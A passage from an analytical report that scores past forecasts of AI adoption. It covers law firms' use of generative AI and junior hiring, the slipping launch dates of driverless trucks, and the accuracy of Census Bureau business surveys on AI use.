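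The association's question about when AI would become mainstream in the profession gives clearer evidence that lawyers underestimated adoption. In 2022, before ChatGPT, about 20% expected it within three years and 6% thought it had already happened. In autumn 2025, nearly seven in ten of more than 1,300 legal professionals used generative AI for work, more than double the share a year earlier, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). The survey came from 8am, which sells software to law firms, but other figures from 2026 are similar. Penton's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law firm lawyers used AI at least weekly, and Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) gives 83% for any use at work. If "mainstream" means that most lawyers use AI, about three-quarters of the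 2022 respondents either expected it later or had no view.

Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology used legal AI tools in 2025. Firms chose which questions to answer, so those without such tools could have skipped this one. Within the firms, a smaller share of lawyers used AI than used older software such as electronic billing.

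### Hours saved and work changed

Lawyers overestimated how much AI would change their work once they had it. Bloomberg Law's *AI in Law Firms* (2025) compares the effects law firm lawyers expected from generative AI in 2024 with the effects they reported in 2025. In 2024, 75% expected more automated workflows, and in 2025, 37% reported them. For alternative fee arrangements, such as a fixed price for a case, the figures were 39% and 9%. The 2024 survey did not ask for forecasts for a single year, so some of these changes may come later.

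A one-year forecast was no more accurate. In 2025, 29% of professionals in law, tax, risk and government told the Thomson Reuters Institute that generative AI would be central to their workflow within a year. The Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that the share who called it central had risen by only 3 points, about a tenth of the share who had expected the change. Over the same year, the share whose organisations used generative AI rose from 22% to 40%, and it reached 41% at law firms. The survey covered several professions, but lawyers started from a similar position. In LawNext's *Over 95% of Legal Professionals Expect Gen AI to Become Central* (2025), 15% of law firm respondents called the technology central and 78% expected it to become so within five years.

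Forecasts of time saved have held up better than those about workflows. In 2024, 1,200 legal professionals told Thomson Reuters that AI would save them three hours a week within a year, seven by the third year and up to 11 after five (New Law Journal, *Lawyers predict increased time saving with AI*, 2024). Across all the professions surveyed, the forecast was four hours within a year and 12 within five. In the next year's survey, the figure was five hours a week, or 240 a year (Croft, *AI to free up 240 hours per year for lawyers, report says*, 2025).

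The closest measure of the outcome is a later Bloomberg Law survey of more than 750 legal professionals, in which lawyers who used generative AI reported an average time saving of less than an hour a day. That is less than five hours over a five-day week, which fits the lawyers' forecast of three hours and may fit four. The figure leaves out lawyers who did not use AI and so saved nothing, and it relies on respondents' guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken.

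Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, turned their forecast of hours saved into a much larger one. A Fortune article (2024) about its report put the gain for American lawyers at 266 million hours a year and more than $100,000 in billable time per lawyer. At 200 hours a year per lawyer, the first figure assumes that about 1.3 million people, roughly every lawyer in the country, would save four hours a week. The second assumes that each of them could sell every hour saved, which the lawyers had not forecast.

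Lawyers and their managers forecast too much replacement, if their answers about Watson count as forecasts. They underestimated use only for a short period around ChatGPT's release. Before that, they planned to buy more AI than they did, and since then they have mostly expected deeper change than has occurred.

### Why firms bought AI and kept hiring

Most law firms bill by the hour. Suppose a firm charges $500 an hour for a first-year associate, and AI cuts a ten-hour document review to four hours. The firm's revenue falls from $5,000 to $2,000 unless it raises its rates, charges a fixed fee or finds the associate six more hours of work. If the firm removed the associate, it would lose the remaining $2,000 too, unless clients agreed to pay for the software. Firms therefore have a reason to use AI for better or additional work, but little reason to use it to cut staff.

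Best Law Firms' *Law Firm AI ROI* cites Harvard interviews in which 90% of firms expected total hours to stay about the same or grow. In its own survey of nearly 5,000 American firms, more firms reported greater efficiency without billing fewer hours than reported cutting the hours for certain tasks. According to LawNext, among the mid-sized firms in a 2025 SurePoint Technologies report, nearly a third expected AI to reshape how they billed, but none had made such a change.

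Lawyers are also personally responsible for what they file, no matter who or what drafted it. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, 47% of professionals surveyed said the individual professional is ultimately responsible for an error in AI-assisted work. Someone must therefore check the AI's work, and the cheapest qualified person is usually a junior lawyer. Liability also keeps radiologists checking their software.

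Lawyers can't easily skip checking AI output, because language models sometimes invent court cases that sound real. SurePoint's report cites a database in which US courts recorded 487 instances of AI errors in court documents in 2025, more than ten times the 2024 total. Licensed lawyers were responsible for 37.8% of them, or about 184. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for filing documents full of errors. Newer models may invent fewer cases, but firms are unlikely to stop checking after seeing a rival apologise to a judge.

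Clients push firms to use AI, but not necessarily to cut staff. Thomson Reuters found that 78% of corporate clients considered it very important or essential that AI improve the quality of the services they bought, but only 6% got this from most or all of their providers. About a third had reconsidered their relationship with a firm that was falling behind, or planned to within a year. Clients' instructions to firms are less clear, however. The Thomson Reuters Institute found that fewer than 20% of corporate clients require outside firms to use AI, and that 40% of professionals had been told to use it by some clients and not to by others.

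The 2011 and 2015 surveys asked law firm leaders about technology, but whether software would replace first-year associates depended at least as much on fees, liability and clients. Managing partners know these subjects better than almost anyone, and most of them did not predict that it would. It is hard to tell whether the minority who could envision it ignored these obstacles or just answered the question literally.

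### Current forecasts about junior lawyers

Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer graduates from the class of 2025 than from the class of 2024, a fall of 7.5% and the first since the class of 2014. NALP had correctly forecast this a year earlier, along with declines in federal and public interest hiring. It now expects large-firm hiring to fall again for the class of 2026, because firms took on fewer students for the summer jobs from which they recruit.

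How much AI contributed to the fall is disputed. In her commentary on the figures, NALP's director, Nikia Gray, leaves open whether firms are correcting after several years of unusually heavy hiring or changing their staffing permanently, partly because of generative AI. In *The Job Market for New Law Grads*, Leipold blames uncertainty about generative AI for a significant contraction in large firms' recruiting. He ran NALP for more than 18 years, so both know the sector well from the trade body's side. Hiring figures alone would look the same whether firms cut their intake because AI was already doing the work or because they feared what it would do.

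Managers' plans point to fewer juniors but more associates. Law360 Pulse's *Law Firms' Junior Roles At Risk From AI, Report Says* (2025) describes a report by Citi and Hildebrandt Consulting in which 86% of large firms planned to have more associates through 2027, while only 35% planned larger first-year classes. Firms can do both by hiring experienced associates from one another, but they cannot all do so for long, because someone has to train those associates first. Legal professionals surveyed by Thomson Reuters also predict that AI will add 1.7 years to the time a junior needs to develop trusted judgment.

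In the 2024 edition of the Citi and Hildebrandt report, 91% of law firms expected AI to leave their ratio of equity partners to other lawyers unchanged by 2026, and 43% expected an effect within a decade. A year later, a quarter expected the ratio to change by 2027 and 63% by 2035. The ten-year forecast moved by 20 points in one year, so it deserves little weight on its own, though the direction of the change may be informative.

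The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) asked legal professionals the most direct recent question, whether AI would replace entry-level lawyers within five years. Of 84 respondents, 58.3% said no, 20.2% said yes, 13.1% were unsure and the rest did not answer. The editor drew them from a personal network and warned that they knew far more about AI than the typical lawyer, so the figures are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. They are still a better forecast than the answers about Watson, because respondents were stating what they believed would happen. The question did not specify whether "replace" meant hiring fewer entry-level lawyers or none, so by 2031 the answer could be yes on one reading and no on the other.

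## Trucking: launch dates for driverless trucks

Companies developing driverless trucks have named launch dates, often in presentations to investors. Their forecasts are therefore much easier to check than the answers of law firm leaders, whom Altman Weil asked only what they could envision.

Most of these suppliers are working on Level 4 automation, in which the vehicle drives itself without a human backup, but only under set conditions, such as mapped highways in good weather. They usually plan to start with hub-to-hub service, in which the truck drives itself on the highway between depots near the exits and people drive the streets at each end.

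A launch here means that a truck carries paid loads on public roads with nobody on board. This excludes the paid freight that several companies have hauled for years with a safety driver at the wheel. It also excludes the trucks that Kodiak, a California company, has supplied to Atlas Energy Solutions, which hauls sand to oil wells in west Texas. Those trucks have nobody on board, but they run mostly on private roads.

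After a launch, the measure of adoption is the share of the fleet that is driverless. The US has about 3 million tractor-trailers, so 1% would be 30,000 trucks.

### What seven companies promised

| Company | Date promised (year of promise) | What happened | Slip by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto, bought by Uber in 2016 | No firm public date | Uber closed the truck programme in July 2018 | Can't be scored |
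| TuSimple, test run | End of 2021 (2021) | 80-mile run in Arizona, December 2021 | None |
| TuSimple, trucks built with Navistar | 2024 (2020) | Partnership ended in 2022, and TuSimple left the US market from late 2023 | Never launched |
| Embark | 2024 (2021) | Sold in 2023 | Never launched |
| Waymo | The next few years (2022) | Put trucks aside in July 2023 to focus on taxis | Can't be scored |
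| Kodiak, highway service | 2024 (2024) | Planned for the end of 2026 | At least 1.9 years |
| Aurora | Late 2023 (2021) | Launched in spring 2025; service without an observer from July 2026 | 1.3 or 2.6 years |
| Daimler Truck and its subsidiary Torc | 2027 (2023) | Not yet due | None yet |

Four companies promised a commercial driverless service by the end of 2023 or 2024, and none met its date. The median delay across all four is at least 1.9 years. An average of only the companies that eventually launched would understate the delays, because it would leave out TuSimple and Embark, which gave up. A 2021 forecast that no company would be running such a service at the end of 2024 would have been correct.

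Only TuSimple kept a promise, and it was the easiest one. Its truck drove from Tucson to Phoenix with nobody on board, but this was a test, and company vehicles and police accompanied the truck. Otto's best-known trip, a beer delivery across Colorado in October 2016, had a driver in the sleeping compartment.

Kodiak's first driverless trucks for Atlas started work around the end of 2024, so the company was on time under a looser definition of a launch. By autumn 2025 it had ten driverless trucks working for Atlas. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company still expected to start its highway service by the end of the year.

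### Aurora's revisions

Aurora was the first of these companies to launch. In July 2021, while preparing to go public, it told investors that its trucking service would start in late 2023. By November 2022 it had moved the date to the end of 2024, which it repeated with its quarterly results (Aurora, 2022). In autumn 2024 it moved the date again, to April 2025, and planned to start with a single truck between Dallas and Houston, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. Aurora made the first runs in late April 2025 and announced the launch on 1 May.

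About two weeks later Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs. Aurora said Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in the trucks. The observers did not drive, so Aurora kept calling the trucks driverless. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, nearly all of them with a person in the cab.

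To get round the problem, Aurora bought trucks from another maker, International, and had a contractor fit them with its equipment. It planned to run them without observers from the second quarter of 2026. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reported their launch on 22 July, three weeks after the quarter ended.

| Aurora's forecast | Date promised | Slip to the launch of 2025 | Slip to service without observers |
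|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | End of 2023 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| November 2022 | End of 2024 | 0.3 years | 1.6 years |
| October 2024 | April 2025 | None | 1.2 years |
| October 2025 | June 2026 | – | 0.1 years |

Aurora's forecasts became more accurate as the launch came closer. Its 2021 forecast looked about two and a half years ahead. It was off by more than half that time if the 2025 launch counts, and by slightly more than two and a half years if trucks with observers on board don't count as driverless. Forecasts made less than a year ahead were nearly exact, except that in October 2024 Aurora did not foresee Paccar's request. Aurora's short-range forecasts were much more accurate than those of the customer service managers of 2018, probably because it already had a working product and was forecasting only when it would finish the tests.

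### McKinsey's surveys of industry leaders

The consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed leaders of companies working on self-driving vehicles three times, so its results show how far the industry's expected dates have moved. Most respondents are suppliers, including truck and car makers, but they answer as a group and have no product launch to advertise.

In 2021, the 75 executives surveyed for McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* expected hub-to-hub driverless trucks to be commercially available in 2026 or later. In the summer of 2023, respondents to the survey in McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* expected fully autonomous trucking to become viable between 2028 and 2031. In the next survey, reported in McKinsey's *Where to next?*, the expected date moved from 2031 to 2032.

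| | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | Third survey, about 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-to-hub trucks | 2026 or later | Not given separately | 2029 |
| Fully autonomous trucking | Not given separately | 2028–2031 | 2032 |
| Average slip across types of vehicle since the previous survey | – | 2–3 years | 1–2 years |

The 2029 figure comes from FleetOwner's *As ZEV adoption cools, truck OEMs look to autonomous and GenAI*.

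Between 2021 and 2023 the expected dates for self-driving vehicles moved back at least as fast as time passed, so the industry got no closer to its own forecast. Progress since then has been a little better. In 2023 fully autonomous trucking was up to eight years away, and two years later it was seven years away. If the date keeps moving back by half a year every year, the wait will be:

seven years / (1 − 0.5) = 14 years

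That would put viable trucks in about 2039. A single revision is weak evidence for such a trend, but FleetOwner reports that McKinsey's own partners expect nearly the same date, with hub-to-hub operation from 2027 and trucks that drive the whole journey around 2040.

The third survey's date for hub-to-hub trucks may be too late. Aurora's trucks were running between terminals in Texas in 2025, four years before the date industry leaders gave. The survey covers the whole world, and the leaders may have meant a larger service than Aurora's, but the comparison shows that insiders whose forecasts have been too early several times can then become too cautious. A McKinsey partner quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking said that introduction dates used to move back year after year and that there were now real signs of acceleration.

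The 2021 survey was much more accurate than the companies' investor presentations that year. Aurora promised a launch in 2023, and Embark and TuSimple in 2024, while the 75 executives as a group answered 2026 or later. That answer was hard to get wrong, since only a launch before 2026 could contradict it. Aurora's launch did contradict it, by eight months, unless the observers disqualify that launch. Executives from start-ups gave earlier dates than those from established firms, which suggests that the need to raise money explains part of the gap between the survey and the presentations.

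### Fleets, unions and trade associations

People who buy or drive trucks have rarely given dates for driverless ones. Tech.co's survey of freight professionals, *65% of Freight Pros Expect Self-Driving Trucks on US Roads by 2050* (2025), is an exception. Many respondents did not expect much change in the next 15 years. Taken literally, their forecast was far too late, because Aurora's trucks were already on a Texas highway, although with observers. Respondents probably meant trucks they would see every day, and it is too early to score that forecast.

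Fleets also forecast by placing orders. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a large American carrier, has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). Such an agreement is better evidence of what a buyer expects than a survey answer, but Aurora (2026) warns investors that customers may delay, reduce or cancel their orders.

The main trade body, the American Trucking Associations, forecast in 2017 that the country would be short of 174,000 drivers by 2026. The forecast assumed, correctly, that driverless trucks would make little difference before then. The number looks too high, since the association's own estimates of the shortage peaked at about 80,000 in 2021. The association also lobbies for rules that would make drivers easier to recruit, which gives it a reason to forecast a large shortage.

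Drivers' unions have mostly fought over rules. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, the largest American truckers' union, sued in August 2026 to repeal California's new rules for driverless trucks, days before the state issued its first test permits to Aurora and Kodiak. The lawsuit suggests that the union now thinks the trucks are close enough to be worth fighting.

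Suppliers therefore predicted driverless trucks too early, and the freight professionals predicted them too late if any driverless truck counts. The anonymous executives came closest to the date of the first launch. The trade body was more accurate about drivers' jobs than the forecasters who expected mass layoffs.

### Why the launches slipped

The hardest part of highway driving for a driverless truck is handling rare events, which engineers call edge cases. A truck can go thousands of miles without meeting anything unusual, then come upon a ladder in its lane or a police officer waving traffic onto the shoulder. Companies can train the software to handle the edge cases they have seen, but they don't know how many they haven't seen, so they can't tell how much work is left. An engineer who forecasts a launch from the rate of progress on ordinary driving will therefore predict a date that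 is too early.

Test driving cannot settle the question, because serious crashes are too rare. American trucks are involved in about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If a driverless truck had the same rate r, its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, a company would have to drive until that chance fell to 5%:

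n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / 0.000000017 ≈ 176 million miles

According to Paxton, Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, a quarter of 1% of that distance. Aurora reports no collisions attributed to its system. By the same formula, this shows only that such collisions probably happen less than once every 147,000 miles. Human-driven trucks have a police-recorded crash about once every 600,000 miles, whoever is at fault. Aurora's record is encouraging, but a truck that crashed four times as often as human drivers could still have achieved it by luck.

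Companies therefore rely on a safety case, an argument that the truck is safe enough for a particular route and set of conditions. Engineers divide this claim into many smaller ones, for example that the truck will notice a failing tyre and pull over. They support each one with simulations, track tests, road miles and engineering analysis. The company "closes" the case when it has enough evidence for every claim, and only then removes the driver.

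The safety case causes delays in two ways. If a test shows a fault, engineers must change the software and then recheck the claims they had already supported. A new truck model also needs new evidence, because its brakes and steering behave differently. In October 2025, Aurora (2025) promised service without observers if it closed the safety case for the International trucks, which it did three weeks late.

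In September 2026 Kodiak said its safety case for highway service was 93% complete by its own measure. The remaining 7% may contain the hardest claims, so the percentage doesn't show how long the work will take to finish. A year earlier, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, Kodiak expected to launch in the second half of 2026. The expected date is still within that period but has moved to the end of it.

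Federal rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to put out warning triangles within ten minutes, which a truck with no one in the cab cannot do. In January 2023 Waymo and Aurora asked the federal trucking regulator for permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The regulator refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the regulator allowed the lights under a temporary waiver. By then Aurora had been running its trucks for five months, so the rule made extra work for the company but probably did not determine its launch date.

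Driverless trucks also needed a new inspection procedure, because police normally stop trucks at the roadside and ask the driver to work the brakes and lights. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which sets inspection standards in North America, developed one in which trained staff inspect the truck thoroughly before it leaves, and the truck then signals to officers along the route that it has passed. California was a larger obstacle because it did not allow even tests of heavy driverless trucks until 2026.

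The companies also depend on truck makers. In an ordinary truck, the driver is the backup and can steer by force if the power steering fails or use the parking brake if the main brakes fail. A driverless truck needs a second steering system, a second braking system and a separate power supply, which the truck maker must design, test and put into production. A software company can't speed this up much and may not know how far along the maker is.

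In October 2025 Aurora expected to have hundreds of trucks from Volvo, Paccar and International by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Volvo planned to start driverless operations in the first quarter of 2027, and that Paccar's chief executive said his company did not yet plan to take drivers out. That left only International's trucks for 2026, and Aurora had bought those itself.

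Delay then makes funding harder. Aurora expected to spend $175–185 million a quarter in 2025, and at that rate each year of delay costs about $720 million, ten times what the software company Applied Intuition paid for Embark. Investors tend to want a launch before the money runs out, so companies have a reason to promise a date two or three years ahead, whatever their engineers think. Aurora's quarterly loss grew from $201 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $270 million a year later, but it still had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments. Embark had much less money to spare before its sale in 2023.

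In both 2021 and 2023, about 60% of the industry leaders McKinsey surveyed named regulation as the main bottleneck. In the third survey, high cost was clearly the biggest problem, and regulation and liability ranked in the middle. Respondents' estimates of the cost of developing autonomous trucks had risen by 50% to 60% since 2023. Radiologists had also underrated cost.

### Drivers' jobs

Between 2016 and 2018, many forecasts predicted job losses for truck drivers, often very large ones. In December 2016 the White House estimated that automated vehicles threatened 1.3 to 1.7 million heavy-truck driving jobs, nearly all of those in the US, but gave no date. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, forecast that driverless trucks could cut the need for drivers in the US and Europe by 50% to 70% by 2030. It wrote the report with insiders from both industry and labour,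 namely associations of truck makers and hauliers and an international transport workers' union.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.70 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2016 and 2.07 million in May 2024, a rise of about a fifth. The figures exclude self-employed drivers. They also end before Aurora's launch, so automation cannot have affected them. The rise reflects only growth in freight and hiring, which the forecasters did not foresee. The bureau expects about 4% more drivers by 2034.

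The 2030 forecast still has more than three years to run, but it is almost certain to fail. US law limits a driver to 60 hours of work in seven days, so a driverless truck running 20 hours a day would do the work of about 2.3 drivers. Two hundred such trucks would replace about 470 drivers, or 0.02% of the total. New jobs in remote support and local driving would offset some of that loss.

Researchers who study truck drivers' work were more careful. In 2018 the sociologist Steve Viscelli, a former trucker, estimated that automation put about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs at risk. In 2019 the labour economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated 300,000 to 400,000. Both estimates were a fraction of the White House figure because many people counted as heavy-truck drivers work locally, load goods or deal with customers, and a truck that only drives itself on highways can't replace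 them. Neither estimate came with a firm date, so their timing can't be scored, but the researchers reasoned like the radiologists who knew how much of their job was not reading images.

### Can a late launch lead to fast growth?

Suppliers can reply that the launch date matters much less than how fast adoption proceeds afterward. In the formula for the S-curve, a late launch raises m, the date of the midpoint, but doesn't change b, the speed of adoption. Self-driving taxis support this argument, since they also missed many promised dates but now provide more than 700,000 rides a week, over 450,000 of them in the US, according to McKinsey's third survey.

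Aurora had five driverless trucks in October 2025 and 25 in late July 2026, only a handful of which were the new International trucks. It has repeatedly promised about 200 by the end of 2026. The fleet doubled about every four months up to July, but it would have to double every seven weeks to meet that target.

Whether Aurora meets the target depends less on past growth than on Roush, the contractor that fits the trucks with Aurora's equipment. Aurora expected Roush to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year, or about 83 a month, in October. If Roush reached that rate at the end of October, it would finish about 167 trucks in November and December. Together with the 20 to 25 International trucks that Aurora expected to have by the end of September, that would be about 190, plus any that Roush finished in October. The target is therefore possible but leaves almost no time for delays, and a finished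 truck still needs a route and a customer before it carries freight.

Mileage has grown less steadily than the fleet.

| Period | New driverless miles | Miles a month |
|---|---|---|
| May to early October 2025 | About 90,000 | About 18,000 |
| Early October 2025 to January 2026 | About 160,000 | About 48,000 |
| January to June 2026 | About 190,000 | About 35,000 |

The monthly figures assume that Aurora reached each total in the middle or at the end of the month, and other assumptions would make the last two periods about equal. Either way, growth stopped for about half a year. Aurora was waiting for trucks that could run without observers, and a supplier at this stage can grow only in steps, each time it finishes a new vehicle. Weak demand was probably not the reason, since Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* reports that customers had already booked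 all of Aurora's capacity through the third quarter of 2026.

Aurora's small revenue shows that driverless trucking is still at an early stage. Revenue doubled in a quarter to $2 million, and the company expected $8 million in the last quarter of 2026. According to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), Aurora expects its 2027 revenue to be 150% higher than its level in late 2026. That would be fast growth for most businesses, but slower than Aurora's growth in 2026. The slowdown may be partly because Aurora plans to start charging fleets in 2027 to use its driving system in their own trucks, which brings in less money per truck.

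If Aurora reaches 200 trucks, they will be about one in every 15,000 American tractor-trailers. Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* summarises a World Economic Forum projection that autonomous trucks could make up as much as 30% of new US truck sales by 2035. Americans buy roughly 250,000 heavy trucks a year, so 30% would be 75,000. To reach that from Roush's planned rate of 1,000 a year, sales would have to grow about 62% a year for nine years. Driverless taxis have grown faster than that for a few years, but a taxi company can expand within one city, while a truck needs approved routes, depots and service stations along its whole journey.

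## How well businesses predict their own use of AI

Aurora's forecasts for less than a year ahead were nearly exact, and the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of AI use and plans shows whether ordinary businesses can do the same. The managers and staff who reply predict only their own firms' use of AI over the next six months, and the Bureau does not sell AI.

### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

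The sample is about 1.2 million US businesses with employees. It leaves out farms and government bodies, including police forces. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025), the bureau splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and asks each panel to report every 12 weeks for a year, then draws a new sample. Replying is voluntary, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, put the response rate at about 16%. The bureau weights the replies to represent the country's firms by sector, state and size.

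A different panel replies each fortnight, so the results fluctuate. Measured use fell from 5.4% in late February 2024 to 4.8% in early April. A ninth of the firms using AI are unlikely to have given it up in six weeks, so Allen averages four rounds at a time.

Respondents can also answer "don't know". When the bureau tested the AI questions in 2023, some respondents worked in accounts and did not know their firm's technical plans. They generally chose "don't know" instead of guessing.

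The Census Bureau collected no data between 6 October and 16 November 2025, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. When it resumed, it switched to a broader question about AI in any business function. Forecasts that firms made from about April to early October 2025 have no matching outcome, because they fell due either during the gap or after the question had changed.

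### Forecasts and outcomes since 2023

| Forecast made | Use at the time | Expected within six months | Use about six months later | Error in points (+ means too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.8–5.4% | +0.9 to +1.5 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% | +0.9 |
| April 2024 | 4.8% | 6.8% | About 5.7% | +1.1 |
| End of 2024 | About 6% | 9.2% | About 9% to 9.7% | −0.5 to +0.2 |
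| Autumn 2025 | About 10% | About 14% | No comparable figure | – |
| End of 2025, new wording | 18% | 21–22% | 19.8% to just over 21% | 0 to +2 |

The figures up to April 2024 come from a paper and a later poster of the same title, both by Bonney and colleagues. The 5.7% figure for September 2024 is calculated from Allen's finding that use rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, over the next year.

All three forecasts that businesses made in 2023 and early 2024 were too high by about 1 point. That was a large error, because the firms expected use to rise by only 1 to 3 points. In April 2024 they expected a rise of 2 points and use rose by 0.9, a conversion ratio of about 0.45. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate as the businesses' forecasts in September 2023 and April 2024, and more accurate in February 2024.

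The forecast from the end of 2024 was much better. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reports that 9.2% of businesses expected to use AI. Allen found that use was in line with expectations by the end of June 2025, and the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, cites a Census figure of 9.7% for early August. A forecast of no change would have been about 3 points too low. Use rose from 4.6% to 5.7% in the first eight months of 2024, and at that pace it would have reached only about 7% by June 2025.

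Nathan Goldschlag, an economist who helped to write the Census paper, compared each forecast with the use measured six months later and found the same thing. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its earlier trend until it sped up at the start of 2025. Businesses anticipated the change by about six months, which is the strongest evidence in the survey that their forecasts contain information that a trend line does not.

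The accuracy of forecasts made at the end of 2025 depends on which 2026 figure they are compared with. The Census Bureau measured AI use at 19.8% in the round ending on 3 May. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that Highfill and Samuels compared expected use of just over 20% with actual use of just over 21% across the second quarter. The quarterly figure is probably the fairer comparison, because forecasts made in late November and December were for late May and June. By that measure, the error was about a percentage point or less.

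Scoring the autumn 2025 forecast requires estimating the effect of a change in the survey question's wording. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts the last readings under the old wording at about 10% of firms using AI and 14% planning to. The new wording raised measured use by 7 points. If it would have raised the forecast by the same number of points, firms expected about 21%; if by the same proportion, they expected about 24%. Use the following spring was around 20%, so the forecast was slightly too high, by about one point or four.

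### Did generative AI change the direction of the error?

The AI questions began ten months after ChatGPT appeared, so the survey has no earlier predictions for comparison. More than a year after ChatGPT's release, businesses still expected more adoption than they achieved, so generative AI did not immediately make their predictions too cautious.

The error later changed direction for a short time before forecasts and actual use came close together. Highfill and Samuels call this pattern a learning curve. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, at the start of that curve, businesses expected use to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%. The Census shares in the table imply faster expected and actual growth, but they also show that businesses expected too much.

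Three forecasts that were too high followed by two that were about right may not show a learning curve. Firms may have learned to judge themselves better, or they may have kept making the same slightly hopeful forecasts while the technology improved enough to catch up with them. The paper says a longer series is needed before the improvement can be called a trend, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis advises anyone forecasting AI's economic effects to allow for how inconsistent business expectations have been.

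Firms may underestimate their future use of a technology that is taking off because they cannot plan for uses they have not thought of. In the winter of 2023–24, 81% of the firms that did not plan to use AI told the Census Bureau that it was not applicable to their business, and only 0.9% said that they had tried it and been disappointed. Opinions then changed quite fast. According to *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025), the share of firms that did not intend to use AI within six months fell from 74% to 66%.

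Undecided firms matter even more, because the headline forecast in effect counts them all as non-users. Bonney and colleagues found that 23% of firms did not know whether they would be using AI in six months, while only 6.5% said yes. If one in ten of the undecided firms had started using AI, they would have added more than 2 percentage points to adoption, compared with a total expected rise of 1.5 points. The survey's forecast therefore tends to be too low, but until late 2024 the optimism of the firms that said yes was large enough to hide this.

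### The sectors closest to the earlier cases

Of these sectors, only professional services, which includes law firms, has a clear recent result. About 33% of its firms used AI at the end of 2025, by Allen's figures, and Goldschlag found that they expected use to rise by about 3 percentage points in six months. By the second quarter of 2026, it had risen by more than that, according to TechInformed. Lawyers' forecasts had also been too low in 2023.

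The survey provides only a rough test of forecasts in health care, transport and administrative support (the sector that includes outsourced call centres). Goldschlag puts the standard errors of its sector figures at 1 to 3 points. In early 2024 transport and warehousing ranked just above construction, where 1.4% of firms used AI and 2.2% expected to. An expected rise that small is within the sampling error, so these data can't show whether trucking firms' forecasts were accurate. The same problem applies, less severely, to health care and administrative support, which ranked next to each other in the middle of the list.

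Allen points out that the health care figures exclude drug companies, which count as manufacturers, and many life-science research firms, which count as professional services. This may be part of why health care lags those sectors. A dental practice with four staff also counts as much in the figures as a hospital group with its own radiology department.

### Heavy users and light users

There is little evidence that firms that already use a lot of AI predict their future use of it better than other firms do.

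Finance is a good test because its AI use has gone from light to heavy since the survey began. In the winter of 2023–24, 6.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, and the sector expected that share to rise 3.3 points, to 10.2%. Allen reports that use in the sector grew by 9.3 points, or 127%, in the year to September 2025, which implies that it was only 7.3% in September 2024. The forecast was about 3 points too high, and use had risen only about an eighth as much as expected. By September 2025, use was 16.6%. At the end of 2025, when about 30% of the sector's firms used AI under the survey's new wording, the sector expected to add about 3 points and added more. Its forecasts went from much too high to too low in under two years, while the national forecast stayed within a point or two of actual use.

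The information sector, which includes software and media companies and uses AI the most, did not underestimate its future use. In May 2026, about 42% of its firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the Census Bureau found no significant change in that figure since December. Actual use in May was 39.7%, so the December forecast was probably a little high, though the gap is within the sampling error.

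In November 2025, manufacturing and wholesale firms, which were among the lighter users of AI, expected their use to rise by 5 to 6 percentage points. The Census Bureau describes use in many sectors as relatively steady over the following months, so some of these forecasts may have been too high. If so, some heavy users underestimated their future use at the end of 2025, while some light users overestimated it. Firms could easily make both mistakes if adoption follows an S-curve, but the evidence for this pattern is thin.

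In the winter of 2023–24, when forecasts were generally too high, larger firms also used AI more and expected a bigger increase. Firms with at least 250 employees expected their use to rise from 7.2% to 11.0%, and firms with one to four employees expected a rise from 5.5% to 7.0%. Large firms' use has also been less steady since. Gizmodo reported that it slipped from 14% to 12% between June and late summer 2025.

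The question is harder for large firms to answer, because the person responding may not know what other departments have bought. Bonney and colleagues found that firms answering "don't know" about their current use of AI had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for firms using AI and 19 for firms not using it.

### From plan to use in the same firm

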